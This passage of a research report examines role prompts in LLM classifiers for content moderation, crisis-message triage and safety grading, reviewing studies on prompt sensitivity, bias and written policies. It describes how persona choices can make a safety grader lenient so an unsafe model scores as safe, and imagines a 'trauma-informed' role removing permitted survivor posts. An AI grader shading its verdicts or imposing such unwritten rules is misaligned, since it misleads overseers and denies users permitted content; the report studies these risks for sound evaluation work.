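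The optimised prompt and the value profile did about equally well overall, but they made different mistakes. The researchers therefore compared ways of combining all four labels. One gives each prompt a vote with the weight

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

so prompts that are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time get weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The best prompt then outvotes the other two together. This weighting is ideal only if the prompts' errors are independent, which is unlikely for four prompts to one model.

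Atil and colleagues' own method trains a small classifier, a support vector machine, on the four labels. It learns which final label best fits the group's answers when they form a pattern such as "offensive, not offensive, offensive, offensive". Unlike a weighted vote, it can learn that a particular combination of labels is misleading. They report that it was the only method that consistently beat every individual prompt, and that it also beat majority voting. They judged this mainly by counting wins in McNemar's tests, which does not measure how large the gains were.

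Simple voting also did reasonably well. The researchers tried every subset of the four prompts and kept whichever gave the best unweighted vote on the test data. Because they chose the subset with hindsight, the result shows the most that such a vote could achieve. The vote usually beat the value profile alone, but only equalled it for Asian women, Black women and Native American men. Even with hindsight, then, voting does not reliably improve on one well-made prompt.

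The learned method may be more complicated than it needs to be. Four yes-or-no labels can form only sixteen patterns, so a table with sixteen rows could express any rule the classifier learns. A developer could fill in each row with the label that most people in the group gave to posts with that pattern. Part of the method's advantage might also come from learning how readily each group calls posts offensive, and a separate cut-off for each group could account for that. Both alternatives are easy to explain to an auditor and worth testing before a more complex combination.

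These methods all combine several prompts for one persona, whereas a panel of experts combines different roles. To save money, a developer might use a panel only when the baseline's judgement is uncertain. For a comment such as "Women make better managers because they're natural carers", the panel could include a moderator, a linguist and an employment lawyer. The developer could then use another prompt to weigh their arguments and decide whether the comment is sexist.

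The possible gain depends on how many cases are uncertain. Suppose the baseline is confident on 850 of 1,000 comments and labels 90% of those correctly, but only 60% of the other 150. Its overall accuracy is 85.5%. If the panel labels 70% of the uncertain comments correctly, it corrects a net 15 labels and raises overall accuracy to 87%. The panel can't correct the baseline's 85 confident mistakes because it receives only the uncertain comments.

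A fair test would try simpler alternatives on the same 150 comments, such as a majority vote over three runs of the baseline prompt and a vote over three paraphrases of it. If either also reaches 70%, the benefit comes from repetition and the expert roles are unnecessary. In Pinzuti and colleagues' test, three examples per class raised accuracy by at least 21 points, so clear definitions and labelled examples may help more than any panel.

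Another simple option is to use different models, which may share fewer mistakes than different roles in one model. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 project in which Horych and colleagues labelled 48,330 texts for media bias by majority vote among three models. Classifiers trained on those labels performed close to, or better than, classifiers trained on experts' labels. The project tested media bias rather than abuse, and its result doesn't isolate the benefit of voting, but none of the models had to play an expert.

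For uncertain messages about abuse, the most important comparison is between the panel and trained human reviewers. If the reviewers would label 135 of the 150 uncertain cases correctly and the panel labels 105 correctly, using the panel saves 150 human decisions but adds 30 errors. A team can decide whether this is worthwhile only after checking what kinds of messages the additional errors involve.

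## Deciding whether to rely on a role in safety-relevant work

A wrong label can get a post removed when it broke no rule, leave a message from someone in danger unread, or make an unsafe model look safe. A role could contribute to any of these errors. Researchers have tested the wording of prompts for safety graders fairly thoroughly, but almost nobody has tested care-oriented roles in systems that sort messages by risk.

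### Moderating posts

According to Kath and colleagues, large platforms usually can't afford to run a language model on every post. Small, fast classifiers handle most posts, and the language model gets the ambiguous ones, such as those involving sarcasm, cultural references or complex harassment. Those are also the posts whose labels a role is most likely to change.

The main danger is that the role becomes an unwritten policy. Suppose a platform's rules ban threats and slurs, its prompt adds "You are a trauma-informed moderator," and the model starts removing survivors' graphic accounts of assault because they might distress other readers. No rule forbids these accounts, and nobody at the platform decided to ban them. Reading the rules would not have helped users predict the removals, nor would it help the policy team find the cause.

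Civelli and colleagues came closest to demonstrating this when they found that political personas changed which attacks the larger models caught, depending on who was attacked. But their prompts asked for the persona's biases, so we can only infer that a plain professional role can change a platform's policy in a similar way.

Teams on the same platform may believe they apply the same rules when one writes "You are a content moderator" and another writes "You are an experienced trust and safety reviewer", but the difference in wording may change the model's judgements. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compared twenty prompts with the same meaning and found that they often produced different labels, even on the unemotional task of sorting questions by the type of answer they need. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a prompt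 moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference.

Neither study involved abuse or hatred, so we don't know how much two moderation teams' labels would differ. If their prompts led to different labels on 5% of posts, as the two neutral wordings did in the earlier invented test, the labels on 5,000 of every 100,000 posts would depend on which team handled them.

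In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (2022) also requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content that is illegal or breaks their terms, such as by removing or demoting a post or suspending an account. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the post breaches and why, any use of automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. There are a few exceptions, such as deceptive bulk advertising.

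The Act does not require a platform to publish its prompts, but a role is neither a law nor a contract term. If the trauma-informed role is the real reason a platform removed a survivor's post, the platform either has no term to cite or has to cite one that the post doesn't break.

Having the model write the statement doesn't solve this, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the label. Kath and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Meguellati in which models explaining toxic language often cleaned it up by leaving out the words that mattered, and a statement like that would hardly be specific. Article 20 also requires platforms above a minimum size to handle complaints about these decisions, and the platforms cannot resolve those complaints by automated means alone. A reviewer handling a complaint needs a written rule to check the post against.

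### Sorting messages by risk to a person

Support services and chatbot developers sort messages so that people in danger get help first. The worst error is usually missing someone in danger. A model given an emotionally intelligent role might overlook calm accounts of violence, and one given a trauma-informed role might flag many harmless messages as urgent, but both effects are inferences from the roles' meanings and from studies of related tasks. The guide for victim-service staff that rules out AI assessments of a survivor's risk would rule out this kind of sorting altogether.

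A role may also leave an existing bias in place. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) used 475 Reddit posts about relationships, each with one apparent victim and one apparent perpetrator. They made four versions of each post, one for each combination of a male or female writer with a male or female partner. Four models then answered a questionnaire about each version, including whether it described partner violence.

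When the writer was a man, all four models found partner violence less often if his partner was a woman than if his partner was a man. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's model, which the paper names inconsistently. Its "yes" rate fell from 17.1% with a male partner to 12.2% with a female partner, a difference of about 23 posts. For the same post, the odds of a "yes" (the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of any other answer) were about half as high when the perpetrator was female (odds ratio 0.504). This ratio looks more extreme than the percentages because it compares versions of the same post. When the writer was a woman, her partner's gender made almost no difference to this model.

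The study shows that the answers changed with gender, but it can't show which were right because no human labelled the posts. The published figures also probably contain a mistake, because Gemini's results for two men are identical to its results for two women on all ten questions, even though the model ran with a lot of randomness.

Prama and colleagues did not test a role, but nothing in "You are a trauma-informed counsellor" addresses this bias. A role that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to every post could even widen the gap. If it doubled the odds of a "yes" for both groups, the rates for OpenAI's model would rise from 17.1% to 29.2% for men with male partners and from 12.2% to 21.8% for men with female partners. The model would identify more victims in both groups, but the difference would grow from 4.9 to 7.4 points. Explicit criteria don't guarantee a fix either, because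 the questionnaire was already based on established descriptions of abuse. A developer has to test for the bias by swapping the genders in the test messages and running them with and without the role.

Many systems also reply to the writer, and a caring reply can hide a poor decision. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sent six models posts about suicidal thoughts and distress, adding a first sentence such as "I'm an immigrant", "I'm White" or "I'm a student". With one of their two system prompts, which asked only for a helpful and empathetic assistant, each model recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources about equally often for marginalised and majority identities.

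But the replies sometimes explained the writer's distress differently depending on the writer's stated identity. For a writer worried about rent, the reply to the version with "I'm White" mentioned financial worries, while the reply to the version with "I'm an immigrant" mentioned immigration status instead. On a set of self-harm posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 8.7% of its replies to members of marginalised groups and 0.3% of its replies to members of majority groups. For immigrants the figure was 34%. Such a reply sounds attentive, so a supervisor who checked only its tone would probably approve it.

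The other prompt was a protocol, written with a clinician, that gave separate instructions for three levels of concern (crisis, elevated and standard). With the protocol, the models offered crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies and blamed the writer's identity in less than 1%. Between 1% and 5% of replies had at least one problem on a 29-item checklist of risks, compared with 11% for the best model and 61% for the worst with the empathetic prompt.

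*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol with the same three levels on eight models and three sets of posts. The protocol significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons with a prompt that gave no guidance. Giving the models only a classifier's labels for the post made replies significantly riskier in four of the eight models on the main set of Reddit posts. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused to engage less often (1.2% of the time, down from 12.9%), but its share of risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. In some models, the new problems included unsuitable support services and unnecessary escalation. Passing a correct label to a reply model without instructions on how to use it can therefore make replies riskier.

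Both studies evaluated replies, not labels, so they can't show that explicit risk levels would make a classifier more accurate. Another language model scored the replies. The protocols were also far more detailed than the prompts they replaced and included instructions about safety and crisis resources, so some of the improvement may have come from that detail rather than the risk levels. An empathetic role with those instructions might do just as well.

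### Grading another model's answers

In a safety evaluation, one model responds to requests for harmful help, and a second model, the grader, labels each response harmful or not. The share labelled harmful is used as a measure of the first model's safety. If a role makes the grader too lenient, a developer may release a model that is less safe than its score suggests.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested this kind of role directly. Six models responded to 400 HarmBench requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers with twelve prompts that all used the same definition of harm. Half gave the grader an expert persona, such as "a senior AI safety evaluator", and half were neutral. Zhang also varied whether the grader checked each claim separately or judged the answer as a whole, and wrote three wordings for every combination. The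 table shows the percentage of DeepSeek V3's answers that the grader called harmful with each wording.

| How the grader judged | Expert persona | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | 15.3, 13.3, 33.3 | 21.1, 17.8, 35.1 |
| Whole answer | 29.0, 23.0, 37.4 | 31.8, 20.3, 37.5 |

On average, the persona lowered the rate by about 4 points when the grader worked claim by claim, and hardly at all when it judged whole answers. Rewording a prompt of the same kind changed the rate by up to 20 points. Zhang suggests that the third persona, "a seasoned content safety specialist", may have made the grader stricter. But the third neutral wording, which had no persona, also produced high rates, so something else in the wording must have contributed.

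Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so the study does not show which prompt is most accurate. The effect also depended on the subject. For requests involving copyright, the share of answers labeled harmful varied by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts. For harassment, it did not vary, but only because the grader labeled none of those answers harmful.

Because of this sensitivity, an analyst could pick a persona prompt that gives the result they want and defend the choice as reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 with one expert-persona prompt (5.8% harmful answers versus 7.9%) but less safe with another (16.8% versus 15.0%).

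In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices can change results in social science. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further right on the economy than another's. In 94.4% of cases where no true effect existed, an analyst could find a model and prompt that produced a statistically significant one, and in 68.3% of cases where an effect did exist, the analyst could reverse its direction.

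Honest analysts can also reach wrong conclusions. Even with the most capable models, ordinary practice led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk. This is consistent with the earlier figures, because a choice that matters little on average can still change a particular result if the analyst makes it after seeing the answers.

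In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), Mistral labelled 37.1% of texts as opposed to abortion when the prompt emphasised safety and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 67.5% for humans. Both prompts are easy to justify, yet they produced figures that were far too low. None of these studies reports a case of someone choosing a role to improve a model's safety score, but they show that it would not be difficult.

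The tone of the answers could mislead a grader too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of an answer could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers a grader missed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders recognised explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A grader might also miss kindly worded advice that puts an abuse victim in danger, because it contains no violent language. Nobody seems to have tested whether an empathetic role makes a grader more forgiving of such answers.

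### Written criteria as an alternative

The main alternative to a role is a written policy, such as the ones developers write for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared roles with classification rules, using 64 prompts built from six components that could each be present or absent. A role raised agreement with human labels slightly, by 0.013, while classification rules raised it by about 0.031, more than twice as much. Consistent label wording added 0.016, and asking for step-by-step reasoning and defining the topic each added about 0.006. These results are a reason to write the rules first, but they don't justify removing every role, since a prompt can contain both.

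Models' judgements under written criteria can also change with the wording of those criteria. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models judge whether the recorded actions of AI agents were safe under a written policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same scope, exceptions and threshold, among other features. The researchers measured how often verdicts flipped after the rewording and subtracted the random variation between repeated runs of the original prompt.

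Just moving the exceptions to the front of the policy flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond random variation. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, flipped between 2.5% and 10.5%, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". The four main models were small commercial ones. The rewrites caused no extra flips in a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

The models' verdicts did depend on the content of the policy. Replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe".

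A more serious limit is that models may not follow criteria that conflict with their training, as Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They asked 13 models to label user requests as safe or unsafe under several policies. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On their multilingual test set, the models changed about 5% of their labels when they should have changed over 15%. The models did no better with the researchers' standard policy than with no policy.

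These results are compatible with those of Weng and colleagues. Telling a model to be lenient instead of strict calls for a small adjustment to a judgement it already makes, whereas Alloula and colleagues changed what counts as unsafe. The models seemed able to understand the new policies, since they followed them more than twice as well when the researchers renamed the labels "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety.

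For the message about nightly phone checks, this suggests asking whether the writer reports repeated monitoring by a partner, instead of whether the partner is abusive. The answer to the narrower question may depend less on what the model has learned to call abuse, though nobody has tested this. A role that conflicts with the model's training would presumably be as hard to enforce as a policy that does.

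Even if a model follows a role reliably, its labels are harder to audit than those based on a written rule, because two reviewers may disagree about what a counsellor would have said.

The best argument for roles is still that no list of criteria is complete. A policy on partner abuse may cover phones, money and movement but omit a partner who hides someone's medication or threatens to report them to the immigration authorities. A role that directs the model's attention to control might lead it to notice these cases. Adding a criterion for each new example is slow, and a very long policy is hard to maintain.

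A broad criterion, such as "or any other repeated behaviour that limits the writer's freedom", can do some of what a role does. It is as open-ended as the role, but reviewers can see it and argue about it. The prompt can also supply facts about new slang or events, which a role does not. When Alloula and colleagues explained recent terms that the models might not know, the models' F1 rose by 0.06 on average.

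A developer can also use a role to find gaps in the written criteria without letting it decide real cases. The developer runs a model in that role on a sample of past messages and reads the ones it flags for escalation that the criteria missed. If hidden medication keeps appearing in these messages, the people responsible for the policy can add it to the criteria.

### A procedure for deployment

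The first step is to separate instructions about judgement from instructions about tone. In the classification prompt, a rule such as "Count monitoring a partner's phone as control, even if the writer gives a caring reason for it" replaces "You are a trauma-informed counsellor". The request for warmth goes into a second prompt, used to generate the reply after the classifier has chosen a label. That prompt also needs instructions for each level of risk.

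A developer who still wants a role in the classifier should use human labels to compare the same criteria with and without the role. Role text can also weaken a model's safeguards, which is another reason to test it before use. The developer should choose the wordings, the measure of success and the rule for accepting the role before seeing any results, then report every wording tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend the same for research. They also found that 100 human labels alone protected against false findings better than human labels combined with many uncorrected model labels.

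The team then sets a limit on flips between wordings that mean the same thing. Weng and colleagues treated 5 percentage points above random variation as the smallest difference that matters in practice. That may be a reasonable overall limit, but serious messages need a separate, stricter one. If 1% of messages need escalation, a change in wording could cause the model to miss all of them, and the overall flip rate would be only 1%.

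A small test can't show that the flip rate is below a strict limit. If the true flip rate for serious messages is 5%, a test of 60 serious messages has about a 5% chance of finding no flips (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 serious messages without a flip.

In use, the system can label each message under three wordings and send it to a person if the labels differ. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 messages are borderline, and each wording is equally likely to label them "yes" or "no". On the rest, suppose each wording has a 1% chance of giving a different label from its usual one. If these chances are independent, the wordings will disagree on 75% of the borderline messages (3,750) and about 3% of the others (2,820). People would have to read about 6,570 messages, plus those that all three wordings escalate.

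Reviewers may find many of these cases easy. In Weng and colleagues' tests, 18% to 43% of the flips came from meaning-preserving rewrites on cases that human annotators had labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards. However, a label can be wrong even when the wordings agree. For example, a model that is less likely to recognise violence by women may give the same wrong answer under all three wordings. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of messages on which the wordings agreed, including some labelled "no".

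The last step is to repeat the test after every change to the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions at marking essays and found that every update significantly changed how severely the model marked. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so a newer version is not always a better marker. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that commercial models may also change without notice, so a team that uses one should rerun its test on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

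*OLAF* (2025), a framework for annotation in software engineering, suggests keeping a fixed set of 50 to 100 examples that at least two experts have labelled with good agreement. A set that size is enough to detect a large change in a common label, but testing a classifier for rare emergencies requires many more examples of serious cases.

The retest should include the prompt without the role, because an update may change what the role does. This is an inference, since the essay study did not vary roles, but the check takes little work. Suppose an update raises the neutral prompt's escalation rate from 25% of messages to 30%, while the trauma-informed prompt's rate falls from 32% to 31%. The role's effect has shrunk from seven points to one, but a team that tracked only the deployed trauma-informed prompt would see a one-point change and conclude that nothing had happened. If the human labels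 show that the role no longer helps, the team can delete it.
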